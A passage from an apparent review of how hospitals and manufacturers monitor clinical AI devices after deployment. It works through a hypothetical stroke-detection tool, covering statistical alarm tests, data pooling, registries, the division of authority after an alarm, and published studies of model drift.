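The fixed-floor test assumes that sensitivity is at least 85%. If it is exactly 85%, the test raises an alarm only 5% of the time, however many cases the hospital collects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%, the hospital needs about 342 occlusions, or almost a year's scans. The margin test is slower because the approved version's sensitivity is also an estimate. If the margin is three points and the original test had 400 occlusions, detecting a fall from 92% to 85% would take about 1,700 new occlusions, or more than four and a half years' scans. If the original test had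 200 occlusions, no amount of new data would give an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

Both tests also assume that the device is performing well enough unless the data show otherwise. Dolin and colleagues write that the margin test is useful for showing that performance has been sustained, but the absence of an alarm may only mean that the hospital has too few cases. To show that sensitivity is still above 85%, the hospital would have to assume that it is not and test whether the data contradict that assumption, as in the release test described earlier, which needed about 200 occlusions.

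A hospital that measures performance only after an input test raises an alarm needs fewer labels, but it misses any fall in performance that occurs without a change in inputs. Dolin and colleagues include a separate test for concept drift, but that test also needs labels. They acknowledge that the shortage of labels is an open problem, and suggest surrogate labels and more selective labelling.

They are sceptical of continuous learning as an alternative to testing because it needs frequent labels, makes versions hard to trace, and can fit the model to random fluctuations, so that it loses accuracy without anyone noticing. Their tests don't solve this problem on their own, because they assume that cases within each period come from the same distribution. If the model changes every week, its correct and incorrect predictions don't meet that assumption. The CUSUM in the 2022 study suits a changing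 model better, since it allows both the model and clinicians' behaviour to change.

A hospital can shorten the wait by accepting more false alarms. If it accepts a 20% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%, it needs 57 occlusions instead of 114 to detect a fall from 92% to 85%. This may be reasonable when an alarm leads only to a careful review of recent scans. Hospitals can also shorten the wait by combining their cases. Forty hospitals of this size running the same version would together see 114 occlusions in three days.

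## Connecting the device to its manufacturer and acting on alarms

Forty hospitals can combine their cases only if they all send their results to one place, where someone can compare them and respond if performance falls. The manufacturer is the obvious choice because it can also change the model.

### What the device records and what leaves the hospital

For each scan, the stroke tool would record a case code, the time, the scanner and its software, the model version, the score and whether it raised an alert. It would also record whether a specialist opened the alert and agreed with it. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025), which covers algorithms that make decisions during health studies, describes logs of inputs, outputs, system states and errors, all timed by the same clock. Researchers can use these logs to reconstruct what the algorithm did.

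The version is the hardest item to record for a device that learns. A number such as 4.1 identifies a manufacturer's release, but the model may pass through many states between releases. The software has to number each state and save its parameters, because otherwise nobody can restore a state after the device overwrites it.

Hospitals can report AI results without sending the images. *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (Bialecki, 2024) lists what they send to Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology's (ACR's) registry of AI results. Each result comes with the dates, codes for the patient and the examination, and the manufacturer, model and version of the software that processed the scan. Age, sex, race and ethnicity are optional. Software inside the hospital replaces the patient and examination numbers with codes that only the hospital can translate back. The registry also takes technical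 data about the scanner. Such data can show whether a decline in performance comes from particular machines or manufacturers, according to a guideline cited in the systematic review *Implementing AI in Hospitals to Achieve a Learning Health System*.

A language model can take reference labels from the radiologists' reports. Hospital software first removes the identifying details it detects and sends the text on. The examination code later links each label to the AI's answer. Assess-AI accepts only final reports, which keeps out preliminary readings that a senior radiologist may correct.

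A simpler design sends only daily totals, such as 20 scans, one occlusion, one correct alert and two false alarms. That is enough for a control chart. But if the manufacturer later suspects a problem with one make of scanner, it can't split last month's totals by make.

FAMOS, a monitoring service that the UK regulator, the MHRA, tried out in its AI Airlock, tracks the quality of the inputs, the AI's outputs and how often clinicians agree with them. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* (2025), hospitals see a local version, while manufacturers see anonymised data from several sites. A rise in agreement might mean that the AI has improved or that staff have stopped checking it. The MHRA writes in *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) that this kind of monitoring could detect clinicians relying too much on AI because of fatigue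 or time pressure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests that senior clinicians and safety teams review clusters of disagreements weekly or monthly, along with alert rates, IT complaints and processing times, and again after any incident or software update.

How much control the connection gives the manufacturer is a separate decision. The manufacturer might only be able to see the data and telephone the hospital, or it might also be able to pause learning, move the alert threshold, install another version or switch the tool off. Each extra power allows a faster response, but also lets a manufacturer's mistake reach every hospital sooner. A reasonable compromise is to let the manufacturer pause learning at once, but require the hospital to accept any new version before it goes into use.

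### Why pooling helps, and how it can hide a failing hospital

At one hospital, a CUSUM chart with a threshold of 3 takes 86 days on average to detect a fall from 92% to 85%, and gives a false alarm about once in three years. If the manufacturer instead puts the occlusions from all forty hospitals on one chart, it has to raise the threshold to about 6.5 to keep false alarms equally rare, because the chart covers forty times as many cases. The chart then detects the fall after about 215 occlusions, or five or six days. By then the tool has missed about 15 more patients across the forty hospitals than it would have at 92%, compared with about 240 if each hospital had relied on its own chart.

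The gain from pooling disappears if only one hospital has the problem. If a CT software update lowered sensitivity to 70% there while the other 39 hospitals stayed at 92%, sensitivity across all 40 would be 91.5%, and the pooled chart would hardly change.

The manufacturer therefore needs a chart for each hospital as well. Forty charts with a threshold of 3 would together give a false alarm about every 25 days, and the people who investigate the alarms might soon stop taking them seriously. Raising the threshold to 5 would lengthen the interval to about seven months, but an alarm for the failing hospital would then take 39 days on average instead of 24.

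Comparing hospitals also helps narrow down the cause. If sensitivity falls at every hospital on the day of a new release, the release is the likely cause. If it falls only at hospitals that use one make of scanner, the problem is probably in the images from that scanner.

### Objections to the connection

Patients may not expect a company to receive data about their brain scans. Sending less data partly addresses this concern. The ACR states in its *Assess-AI FAQs* that the scan date is the only protected health information the registry requires, and that hospitals can preview the data before sending them. But even the date can help identify a patient. The hospital in the example sees one occlusion a day, so anyone who knows that a neighbour was treated there for a stroke on 3 May could probably find the record.

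Sending less data also makes monitoring worse for some patients. Participants in the MHRA's workshop on FAMOS warned that it could miss a decline in performance for one group of patients because it did not include demographic data, which hospitals often have only in part. Nobody can enforce a separate performance floor for patients over 85 without knowing which patients are over 85. Sending an age band instead of a date of birth would be a sensible compromise.

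A connection also gives attackers a way in, as IMDRF's draft warned. The workshop participants thought that a dashboard that only passed on performance data, without personal information, would pose a limited risk to patients, similar to that of other connected clinical devices. A connection that can install a new model is more dangerous. The manufacturer can reduce the danger by signing each version cryptographically, so that devices reject forgeries, and by releasing each version to two or three hospitals first.

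Hospitals are seldom paid for the work of supplying labels. A radiologist who spent 30 seconds marking each of 20 results a day as right or wrong would spend about 61 hours a year on it. Language models can do much of this work, but they make the labelling errors described earlier. Hospitals that join Assess-AI also pay the registry. Its listed fees range from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations, and organisations new to ACR's registries pay another $500 to register.

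In *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, Price (2026) argues that US insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring, so poorer hospitals can't afford it and richer ones have little reason to do it. He suggests that the agency in charge of Medicare and Medicaid could pay for the use of AI on condition that hospitals share performance data. That would put the cost on the public programmes that also benefit from safer tools, but it would need a political decision. In the interviews for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants said they were not monitoring AI, many because their projects were still at an early stage. The study suggests that regional networks could help small hospitals.

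The most serious objection is that the manufacturer would be judging its own product. Price gives some reason for concern. In the FDA's database of problems with all kinds of medical devices, manufacturers submit almost 97% of the reports. Nearly a third of reports arrive late, most of those by more than six months. Among reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023, 98% concerned five products, which probably reflects who reports more than which products fail.

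An automatic data feed is harder to delay than a report that somebody has to write. But the manufacturer could still leave out inconvenient cases or dismiss an alarm as false. The remedy is to lock in the calculations before the device goes on sale and to let others see the same data.

The European Society of Radiology takes this approach in its recommendations. Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues (2025), in *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, asked 14 experts to vote on 13 proposals, and 12 reached the required 75% agreement. The main ones are:

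- Hospitals should have access to a platform with continuously collected performance data from the day a device goes into use.
- The platform should show the device's original accuracy with its confidence interval, so that users can recognise a fall.
- Every hospital that uses a device should be able to request combined data from all users.
- Each hospital should collect data through its own system and dedicated staff, and not depend on individual doctors volunteering.
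- The manufacturer should also present a review to users periodically, for example every 6 to 12 months.
- Platforms should follow common standards, so that a hospital can monitor devices from several companies in one place.

The panel's recommendations are expert opinions, and the panel did not test whether they make patients safer. They would make it much harder for a manufacturer to conceal a decline, but none of them sets a performance limit or specifies who may stop a device. The periodic review also could not replace continuous monitoring. If the stroke tool fell to 85% just after one review, a single hospital would miss about 13 extra occlusions in the six months before the next one.

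A manufacturer can also go out of business, leaving the hospital with a working tool but nobody to receive its data or repair it. Retraining the tool would be a lot of work for the hospital. Koen Cobbaert explains in the RAPS handbook that a European hospital becomes an in-house manufacturer, with legal duties, if it changes a device for its own use beyond the manufacturer's plan. Before buying, the hospital could ask the company to deposit the last verified version, its test results and the monitoring software with a third party. Common data standards would also let another organisation take over the monitoring. The tool should stop learning in any case, since no one would be left to test the results.

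### Monitoring by hospitals, registries and federated analysis

A hospital can do the monitoring itself. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a team at Mayo Clinic that has put 17 radiology algorithms into clinical use since 2019 and has recently increased its monitoring of them. The team built these algorithms in-house, so it has far more access and expertise than a hospital that buys a finished product. A local team can look at the images on the same day and knows when the hospital changes a scanner, but it has only a small number of cases to work with.

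The Assess-AI registry has the cases and is independent of the manufacturers. The uses of AI it covers include detecting large vessel occlusion, the condition that the stroke tool detects. It measures how often the AI agrees with the radiologist's report and compares each hospital with national figures and with similar hospitals. Hospitals can then examine the disagreements locally (ACR, *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*, 2026). Thousands of imaging facilities already send data to ACR's other registries (AHRA, *ARCH-AI Assess-AI Helping Hospital Administrators Advance Responsible AI in Medical Imaging*), so many hospitals may find it easy to join.

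If every hospital runs the same version and it gets worse everywhere, each hospital still looks average compared with the others, so the registry would also have to compare results with the approved 92%. It would also need more than a single agreement rate, because overall accuracy barely changes when sensitivity falls to 85%. The ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide* describes monthly updates, which are too slow for a tool that changes every week. The registry also cannot pause or repair the device, so a hospital that sees a fall still has to persuade the manufacturer to act.

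In federated analysis, each hospital does the calculation on its own computers and sends only the result. Combining these results gives the same sensitivity as combining the full records. If one hospital reports that the tool found 27 of 30 occlusions and another reports 50 of 60, the combined sensitivity is 77 of 90.

Privacy rules can still limit monitoring. Many organisations withhold counts below five, because a small count may identify someone. The stroke tool normally misses two or three occlusions a month at one hospital, so this rule would withhold the count in about nine months out of ten. Cryptographic methods can reveal the total for all forty hospitals without revealing any hospital's own count, but that total would hide a failure at a single hospital. After an alarm, someone also has to look at the missed scans, which stay at the hospitals under federated analysis.

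These arrangements can work together. The hospital could keep the full log and watch for sudden failures, the manufacturer could receive results from all sites, and a registry could check the manufacturer's figures.

### ECRI's project with the FDA

A more public form of monitoring is at an early stage in the United States. On 18 November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of the non-profit patient-safety organisation ECRI, said it had won an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in actual use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he was looking for hospitals to take part but gave no timetable, contract value or names of participants.

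ECRI (2026) added on 3 December that it will form an advisory group of hospitals, analyse 12 months of performance data from their AI devices and publish the results on a website. It will also test some devices itself. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027. If data collection starts only then, the full analysis can't appear before the spring of 2028, though existing records might allow an earlier start. ECRI has not said whether it will include devices that keep learning, which would need separate results for each version.

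ECRI also collects reports of individual AI errors through a network that it extended in August. ECRI (2026) surveyed 124 people, mostly managers of quality and safety, and found that 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading in the past year, while 35% were unsure whether they had. This suggests that reports alone are not enough, because people who can't tell whether an error occurred are unlikely to report one.

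### From the alarm to the repair

Price writes that the FDA has not authorised any AI system that changes its own parameters automatically. iLet, which adapts to its user, is an exception, but the claim holds for shared models, so American hospitals have had no authorised device of that kind to practise a response with. They would need to agree in advance who makes which decisions. In an exercise described in Future Medicine's *The Next Frontier of Medical AI*, experts played vendors and hospitals facing an AI failure. Robin Carpenter of Newton's Tree, the company behind FAMOS, said "the group turned on each other" because no one had drawn clear boundaries.

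The following division of authority would suit the stroke tool.

| Step | Who may decide |
|---|---|
| Confirm the alarm | A named stroke physician or radiologist at the hospital, with the manufacturer's analysts |
| Stop learning | The software automatically, the manufacturer or the hospital |
| Roll back | The manufacturer proposes a version and the hospital accepts it |
| Restrict or suspend use | Any clinician for one patient, the hospital's clinical lead for a department, the manufacturer or regulator for all hospitals |
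| Find the cause | The manufacturer, with access to the hospital's scans and staff |
| Recalibrate or retrain | The manufacturer, with the regulator or notified body if the change is outside the approved plan |
| Report | The manufacturer and the hospital, each under its own legal duties |
| Return to normal use | The hospital's clinical lead, after seeing the test results |

An alarm does not have to trigger all of this at once. Participants in the MHRA's workshop suggested one threshold for closer monitoring and a higher one for intervention. On the stroke tool's CUSUM chart, these could be scores of 2 and 4. After a fall to 85%, staff would have about ten weeks on average to investigate before they had to intervene, and the tool would miss about five extra occlusions in that time. The participants also said that intervention must come early enough to limit the harm, so a more dangerous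 device would need lower thresholds.

To confirm an alarm, staff have to rule out faults in the measurement. Suppose the alarm came from eight misses among 33 occlusions. A radiologist rereads those eight scans and finds that three show no occlusion, because the language model had misread their reports. The tool therefore missed five of 30. A tool that still detected 92% of occlusions would miss five or more of 30 about one time in eleven, so the evidence that its performance has fallen is much weaker. But the radiologist should also reread some of the scans that the tool apparently got right, because correcting only the misses can make the tool look better but never worse.

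Learning should stop while this goes on. A pause does little harm, because the device can store new cases and learn from them later. The device also has to save its current parameters and log, or the next update may destroy the evidence.

The hospital and the manufacturer then look for the cause. *Keeping an Eye on AI* suggests considering drift in the model, unsuitable data, a confusing interface, and workload or poor training among staff. If the model still ranks patients well but gives them all lower scores than before, recalibration or a lower alert threshold may be enough. If it ranks them less accurately, the manufacturer has to retrain it and put the new version through the release tests. If night staff are ignoring alerts, none of these changes will help. Some workshop participants warned against retraining at every small deviation, because frequent updates can make a model drift.

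Reporting can't wait until the end, because the manufacturer's legal deadlines begin when it learns of the harm and other hospitals with the same version need an early warning. Cuocolo and colleagues add that a hospital should consider telling the referring doctors and patients if the problem is serious enough. At the workshop, some participants feared that reporting every wrong result would overwhelm the regulator. The MHRA replied that a large number of cases doesn't excuse a failure to report, but that it can arrange special reporting for manufacturers with many cases.

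### When the earlier version is worse

Rollback works well if the latest version caused the problem and nothing else has changed. Suppose the manufacturer verified a version of the stroke tool in January with a sensitivity of 92%. In March the hospital installs new CT software, and the learning model partly adapts to it. By April the model's sensitivity is 84%, below the floor, and the alarm sounds. The January version was not trained on images from the new software and would now detect only 78% of occlusions, so rolling back would add six misses for every 100 patients with an occlusion.

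The hospital can check this before switching by running the January version on recent labeled scans. If those scans include 50 occlusions, the current version might find 42 and the January version 39. The difference is too small to prove which is better, but it gives no reason to expect rollback to help. A verified version should therefore come with a record of the scanners and patients on which it passed its tests.

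An old model can also fail because the hospital has changed its file format, or because the software restores the model's parameters without the matching alert threshold. If the device adapts to one person, that person may have changed. For example, an insulin controller that went back to settings it had learned during an infection, when the user needed more insulin, could give too much once the user had recovered.

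### What it costs to withdraw a tool

Suspending a tool can also harm patients. Suppose the stroke tool's sensitivity has fallen to 80%, so that in 30 days it flags 24 of the hospital's 30 occlusions. If each alert saves 51 minutes, as in the ContaCT comparison, suspending the tool for those 30 days would add about 20 hours in total to the 24 patients' waits. The six patients whose occlusions the tool misses would benefit from the suspension only if the lack of an alert makes them wait longer than they would without the tool. That extra wait would have to average more than 204 minutes per patient for suspension to reduce the total waiting time.

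Total waiting time is a crude measure, because one delay of several hours may do more harm than several short ones. But the calculation shows why a tool below its floor may be worth keeping in a restricted role. The hospital could leave the alerts on, tell staff that a scan without an alert is not reassuring, and have a radiologist read every scan within a fixed time. It could also switch the tool off only on the affected scanner.

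An AI tool is hardest to withdraw when staff have reorganised their work around it. Radiologists may have stopped reading scans in order of arrival, and the hospital may have fewer people on call at night. If a hospital switches the tool off without warning, as one did with a sepsis model, it has to restore the older routine at short notice. In a practice parameter approved in 2026 with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, the ACR asks departments to define stop rules and keep an inventory of their AI tools and versions. Health Data Management suggests drills to test whether such a protocol works. For example, a hospital could turn off alerts for a night to check whether staff still find stroke patients promptly.

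### Thirty days without a connection

Suppose the stroke tool at one hospital loses its connection to the manufacturer for 30 days. It can still read scans and send alerts within the hospital. Before the break, it updated itself every week using labels received through the connection, and the manufacturer verified the current version once a month. During the break, it reads 600 scans, 30 of which show an occlusion.

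The tool could keep learning, freeze its current model or return to the last verified version. The table gives the expected number of missed occlusions in four situations, with the assumed average sensitivity in brackets.

| Situation | Carry on learning | Freeze the current model | Return to the last verified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else goes wrong | 2.4 (92%) | 2.4 (92%) | 2.4 (92%) |
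| Without outside labels, the tool learns from its own answers | 5.4 (82%) | 2.4 (92%) | 2.4 (92%) |
| The last update before the break was faulty | 6.0 (80%) | 6.0 (80%) | 2.4 (92%) |
| The hospital changed its CT software after the last verification, and correct labels are available locally | 3.0 (90%) | 3.6 (88%) | 6.6 (78%) |

Carrying on is the best choice only in the last situation, where it prevents less than one miss compared with freezing. If the labels go wrong, it causes three extra misses, and the manufacturer can't see them. The tool also has little to learn from 30 occlusions, and it can store those cases until the connection returns. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants at the February 2026 workshop said a change control plan should not cover changes that nobody can adequately monitor. By that standard, the tool should stop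 learning.

The choice between freezing the current model and returning to the last verified version is closer. Compared with freezing, returning prevents 3.6 misses if the last update was faulty but causes three if the CT software has changed. The hospital knows whether it has changed its scanners but may be unable to tell whether an update was faulty, so the tool should return to the last verified version by default. If the hospital has changed its scanners, imaging protocols or patient mix since that version was verified, it should instead freeze the current model and have radiologists read scans without an alert as promptly as those with one.

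The manufacturer can't send instructions while the connection is down, so the software needs rules for this beforehand, and someone at the hospital needs the authority to override them. If the break lasts an hour, the device only needs to store its data. After a day without contact, the device could pause learning and alert staff to the pause, and the manufacturer could telephone the hospital. Staff can also count misses themselves. If they suspend the tool when it misses five or more of the 30 occlusions, they will catch a fall in sensitivity to 80% about three times in four.

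When the connection returns, the device sends its stored log, and the manufacturer checks the results before learning resumes. If the tool kept learning while disconnected, its new version has to pass the release tests to stay in use. The log alone can't replace those tests, because 30 occlusions are too few.

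## What studies of clinical use have found

The strongest evidence about monitoring comes from a hospital that monitors an AI system while staff are using it and changes a decision because of what it finds. A replay, in which researchers run a model and a monitor on past patients' records, provides weaker evidence. The changes in the data are real, but the results don't affect anyone's care. In a simulation, researchers create the change themselves or process old images as if they had just arrived.

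There is little evidence from clinical use. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, name only three reports of monitoring in working radiology services, from Mayo Clinic, Stanford and the diagnostics company Unilabs. Almost all the evidence, whether or not it comes from clinical use, concerns locked models.

### Live monitoring that changed a decision

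At Mayo Clinic, Cook and colleagues monitor the 17 in-house algorithms mentioned earlier. The algorithms run about 10,000 times a week in total, and one program that measures body composition accounts for nearly four-fifths of those runs. Most of the algorithms outline organs or blood vessels, or process the image in some other way, and none of them learns in use. Systematic monitoring began in the spring of 2024. Before that, radiologists often discovered a fault when a result failed to appear.

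Two of the problems showed up in a simple weekly count of runs. An algorithm that traces nerve pathways in the brain averages 29 runs a week, but its runs fell to zero after the description attached to the scans changed and the software no longer recognised it. Support staff ran the algorithm by hand on request until the team rewrote the routing rules. Runs of a prostate-outlining algorithm also fell to zero, after a change to the hospital's technical systems. The team learned that an alternative model was already available and retired the prostate algorithm.

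Counting runs works well for algorithms that run as often as these. It works less well for the three that average four runs a week or fewer, because an algorithm that averages three runs a week would have none in about one week in 20 by chance.

A third problem took much longer to solve. A program that outlines arteries in the neck and brain kept failing on images from new photon-counting CT scanners. Staff could see each failure because no outline appeared. A specialist then had to draw one, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. But each case looked different, and although the monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, its running average stayed below 5%. The team traced the failures to large images and thin slices only at the annual review. It then stopped sending the program images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and developed a new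 model for the new scanners.

These decisions all concerned whether the software ran or whether people used it properly. Specialists correct the outlines from three of the algorithms, and the team keeps the corrected versions, so it could measure accuracy over time. Cook and colleagues describe no alarm caused by a fall in accuracy, and they did not test a lower performance limit. An algorithm that visibly produced nothing took months to diagnose, so one that produced plausible but slightly worse outlines could easily take longer.

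The alarm at Israel's Clalit Health Services also occurred while the model was in use. The model ranks chronically ill patients by their risk of hospital admission, so that nurses can follow up those at highest risk. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in one input, the latest result for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme measured in blood. To estimate the effect, Clalit's team reran the model on past data at three-month intervals up to September 2024, with and without a correction. According to *A global log for medical AI*, the shift could have affected the final score if the model had relied more on that input. The alarm detected a real change in the data, but it seems to have made little difference to patients.

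In 2020, a Michigan hospital stopped its sepsis alerts during the pandemic, the best-known case of a hospital switching off a model. The review *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* attributes the shutdown to the model's failure to adapt to a changed mix of patients. The episode is clear evidence that a hospital can withdraw a tool when it stops being useful, but weaker evidence that the model had become less accurate, because sicker patients trigger more alerts even when a model works as well as before. Such models may also have performed poorly from the start. Outside evaluations of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used product of this kind, found that it ranked patients poorly and was badly calibrated in routine use.

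### Four locked systems in one organisation

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) looked back at four AI systems that a large healthcare organisation was using in different clinical fields. It compared each system's performance in validation, in its first six months of use, and afterwards. All four were locked, because the study excluded any system that was retrained often or had its threshold changed in that time.

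None of the four systems kept its validated performance. Calibration drifted in all of them, often before any change in AUROC was detectable. Monitoring based on patients' outcomes was slow because outcomes took time to reach the record. Missing inputs and late-arriving data were earlier signs of trouble and were more closely associated with the decline than changes in the patient population were.

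This study is probably the most relevant evidence that locked systems get worse in live use, but its systems are anonymous and all come from one organisation. It also leaves out systems that were retrained or had their threshold moved, which a hospital may do when it notices a decline, so the results cover only systems that nobody repaired. A sign that preceded a decline may also have appeared many times when no decline followed, which could make it a poor alarm.

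Calibration drift has been known since at least 2017, when Davis, Lasko and colleagues published the study of kidney-injury models mentioned earlier. Later work has turned to what hospitals should do about it. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* recommends a coordinated mix of approaches, some to prevent a decline and others to respond to one.

### Replay: chest X-rays in the pandemic

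*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment. The data were 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 patients, taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A locked model checked each X-ray for 14 findings, and a language program extracted the reference labels from the radiologists' reports.

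In March 2020 the X-rays changed in ways obvious to radiologists, but the model's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, stayed almost the same. A monitor that needed no labels compared recent images and model outputs with earlier ones. It detected the start and end of the first COVID-19 wave, though with a delay. Some delay was unavoidable because the monitor compared samples from 30-day periods that were 30 days apart.

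The steady AUROC may mean that the model kept working just as well, but it did not measure whether the model recognised COVID-19, which was not one of the 14 findings. The average can also hide a decline in a single finding. If AUROC fell by 0.10 for one finding and stayed the same for the other 13, the average would fall by only 0.007. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the averaged measures moved by less than 3%, while the results for individual findings changed more.

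Kore and colleagues also tracked the Brier score, which gets worse when predicted risks are far from what happened. They found it not much better than the other measures at revealing a change, which does not fit easily with Kopanitsa's result. They suggest that the model may have been badly calibrated from the start, so its calibration had little room to get worse.

The monitor also needed a lot of images. In one experiment, the researchers filled part of the newer sample with X-rays of men only. With 500 images in each sample, the monitor did not detect the change even when these X-rays made up half of the newer sample. With 4,000 images in each, it detected the change once they made up 40%. Trillium produced about 4,000 usable X-rays a month, so even a large hospital system would need a month to collect such a sample. A hospital that produced 20 a day would need 200 days.

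The monitor's sensitivity also varied between patient groups. It detected the change when 5% of the sample came only from adults aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 the share had to reach 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they warn that a hospital can't rely on such a monitor to protect every group equally.

### Replay: letting an alarm trigger retraining

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) went further by letting the monitor trigger a model update. They used records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven hospitals in the Toronto area. Their model predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018. Then, for each day of the 18 months from March 2019, they checked the latest 14 days of data for a shift, using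 a method that did not need labels.

A comparison of the whole pandemic period with the time before it showed no shift, but a 14-day window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A short window can therefore catch a change that disappears in a longer average, although it includes fewer patients.

The monitor found no shift when two hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive version. But when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. For patients with diseases of the nervous system, it fell by 0.26 after a change in one of those tests.

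Retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best version updated every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data. Training for longer made the model overfit and forget earlier patterns, two of the harms that continuous learning can cause.

The study provides some evidence that retraining helped, but very little evidence of how much. The paper reports that AUROC was 0.44 higher than a locked model's during the pandemic. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the locked model would have scored at most 0.56, which is close to chance. Yet the paper also reports values between 0.75 and 0.87 for the model in several large groups of diagnoses. The decimal point may be misplaced, since a gain of 0.044 would be closer to the 0.04 to 0.05 that the researchers obtained by training across hospitals, but this is only a guess.

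Even the direction of the effect may be less favorable in use than in this study. The researchers tried many settings for the size of the window, the amount of recent data and the alarm threshold, apparently on the same 18 months from which they report the result. The study replayed past records, so no clinician acted on the predictions. St. Michael's Hospital was one of the seven hospitals, but the records end in August 2020, before CHARTwatch began running there in October 2020. They therefore do not capture the effect that the CHARTwatch team later studied, in which successful treatment changes the labels for the next update.

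### Simulated monitoring at two NHS trusts

Luis and colleagues ran a feasibility study of FAMOS, the British monitoring service from the AI Airlock, installing it at two large NHS trusts. Some of them work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes FAMOS. They fed the service old chest X-rays, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other, and ran two commercial AI products on the images. Neither product changed during the study.

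New results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average, so the data transfer works, but it is much less clear whether the service can detect a failing product. At the first trust it flagged 78 X-rays as unusual, most of which had a real problem, such as a badly positioned patient. But the researchers had set the threshold so that slightly more than 90% of the images fell below it. Because a threshold set this way would flag nearly a tenth of almost any collection, the number of flags cannot show that image quality has changed, though the flags may be useful for finding poor images.

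The service also kept a control chart for each finding that the products reported. Four charts signalled a change, including one in how often a product reported a mass in the centre of the chest. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for running many charts. A service that tracked 40 findings for both increases and decreases would expect four false signals.

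Four readers at each trust reviewed 180 X-rays over three months and accepted or rejected the AI's answer. Agreement with the AI did not rise at the first trust, but at the second the fitted rate rose from about 70% to just over 80%. The readers at the second trust were trainee radiologists who did the reviews around their clinical duties, while those at the first were experienced reporting radiographers with time set aside. The trainees may have begun to trust the AI too much, or they may have learned when it was right. There were no reference labels to show which explanation was correct. No individual reader's chart crossed its control limit.

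The platform deleted raw monitoring records after 30 days, and nobody extracted the second trust's records in time, so most of the results come from one site.

Other simulations use much larger changes than a hospital would normally face. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* assumes 100 images a day for 60 days and tests whether control charts detect a switch from adults to children, or from chest X-rays to images of other body parts. A monitor should catch these changes, but one that does could still miss a seven-point fall in sensitivity.

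The table sets out the main studies, with the strongest kind of evidence first.

| Study | Kind of evidence | Size | Model | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues | Live monitoring, with decisions changed | 17 algorithms, about 10,000 runs a week | Locked | Weekly counts revealed stopped algorithms. Failures on new scanners took months to explain. |
| Kopanitsa | Live systems, studied afterwards | 4 systems | Locked | Missing and late inputs gave earlier signs than outcomes did. |
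| Kore and colleagues | Replay | 78,542 patients | Locked | After the first wave had begun, using monthly samples |
| Subasri and colleagues | Replay | 143,049 patients | Retrained after alarms | During the first wave, using a 14-day window |
| Luis and colleagues | Simulation | 1,462 X-rays | Locked | 20 seconds to display a result, with no measure of accuracy |

### What official records can show

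Official records cover far more devices than these studies do, but in much less detail. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 12 had posted results. Three (0.2%) had a study of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission.

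The numbers may be somewhat higher, because the search relied on ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed and could miss trials that were registered elsewhere or didn't name the product. But even ten times as many would be only 2% of devices. So for nearly all devices, nobody has measured how much patients benefit, and a later fall in performance would reduce that benefit.

Dolin and colleagues report that 9% of AI tools had a surveillance plan, citing a scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved devices. This figure is best read as the share of devices whose documents mention such a plan, since a company may monitor a device without saying so in a public document, or may describe a plan and never carry it out.

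Reports of harm are poorly suited to finding a gradual decline. Suppose the stroke-triage tool's sensitivity falls from 92% to 85% at a hospital with 365 occlusions a year. It then misses about 55 a year instead of 29. No single miss is evidence of a fault, because a tool that works as approved also misses occlusions, and nobody can tell which 26 misses the decline caused.

If staff report one miss in 20, that hospital's reports rise from about 1.5 a year to 2.7, which nobody would notice. Across 40 such hospitals, reports rise from 58 a year to 110. The manufacturer or the FDA might notice that, but the number would also nearly double if twice as many hospitals bought the tool or if staff became twice as willing to report. Telling these causes apart requires knowing how many scans the tool read, how many showed an occlusion and which version was running. Individual incident reports don't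 contain the two scan counts.

As Price pointed out, almost all the FDA's reports about AI devices concern a few products, so a lack of reports about any other product is weak evidence that it is safe. A lack of recalls is also weak evidence, because a manufacturer has to recognise a defect before it recalls a device, and it is easier to notice that software crashes on a particular date than that it is slowly missing more patients.

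### Drift occurs, but nobody knows how often it does harm

The evidence that inputs change is very strong, and includes the live alarm at Clalit, the new scanners at Mayo Clinic and the pandemic X-rays at Trillium. Feng and colleagues cite another case from the pandemic, a model that identified emergency patients at high risk of admission. COVID-19 changed inputs the model relied on, such as breathing rate and how the patient arrived, and its performance dropped.

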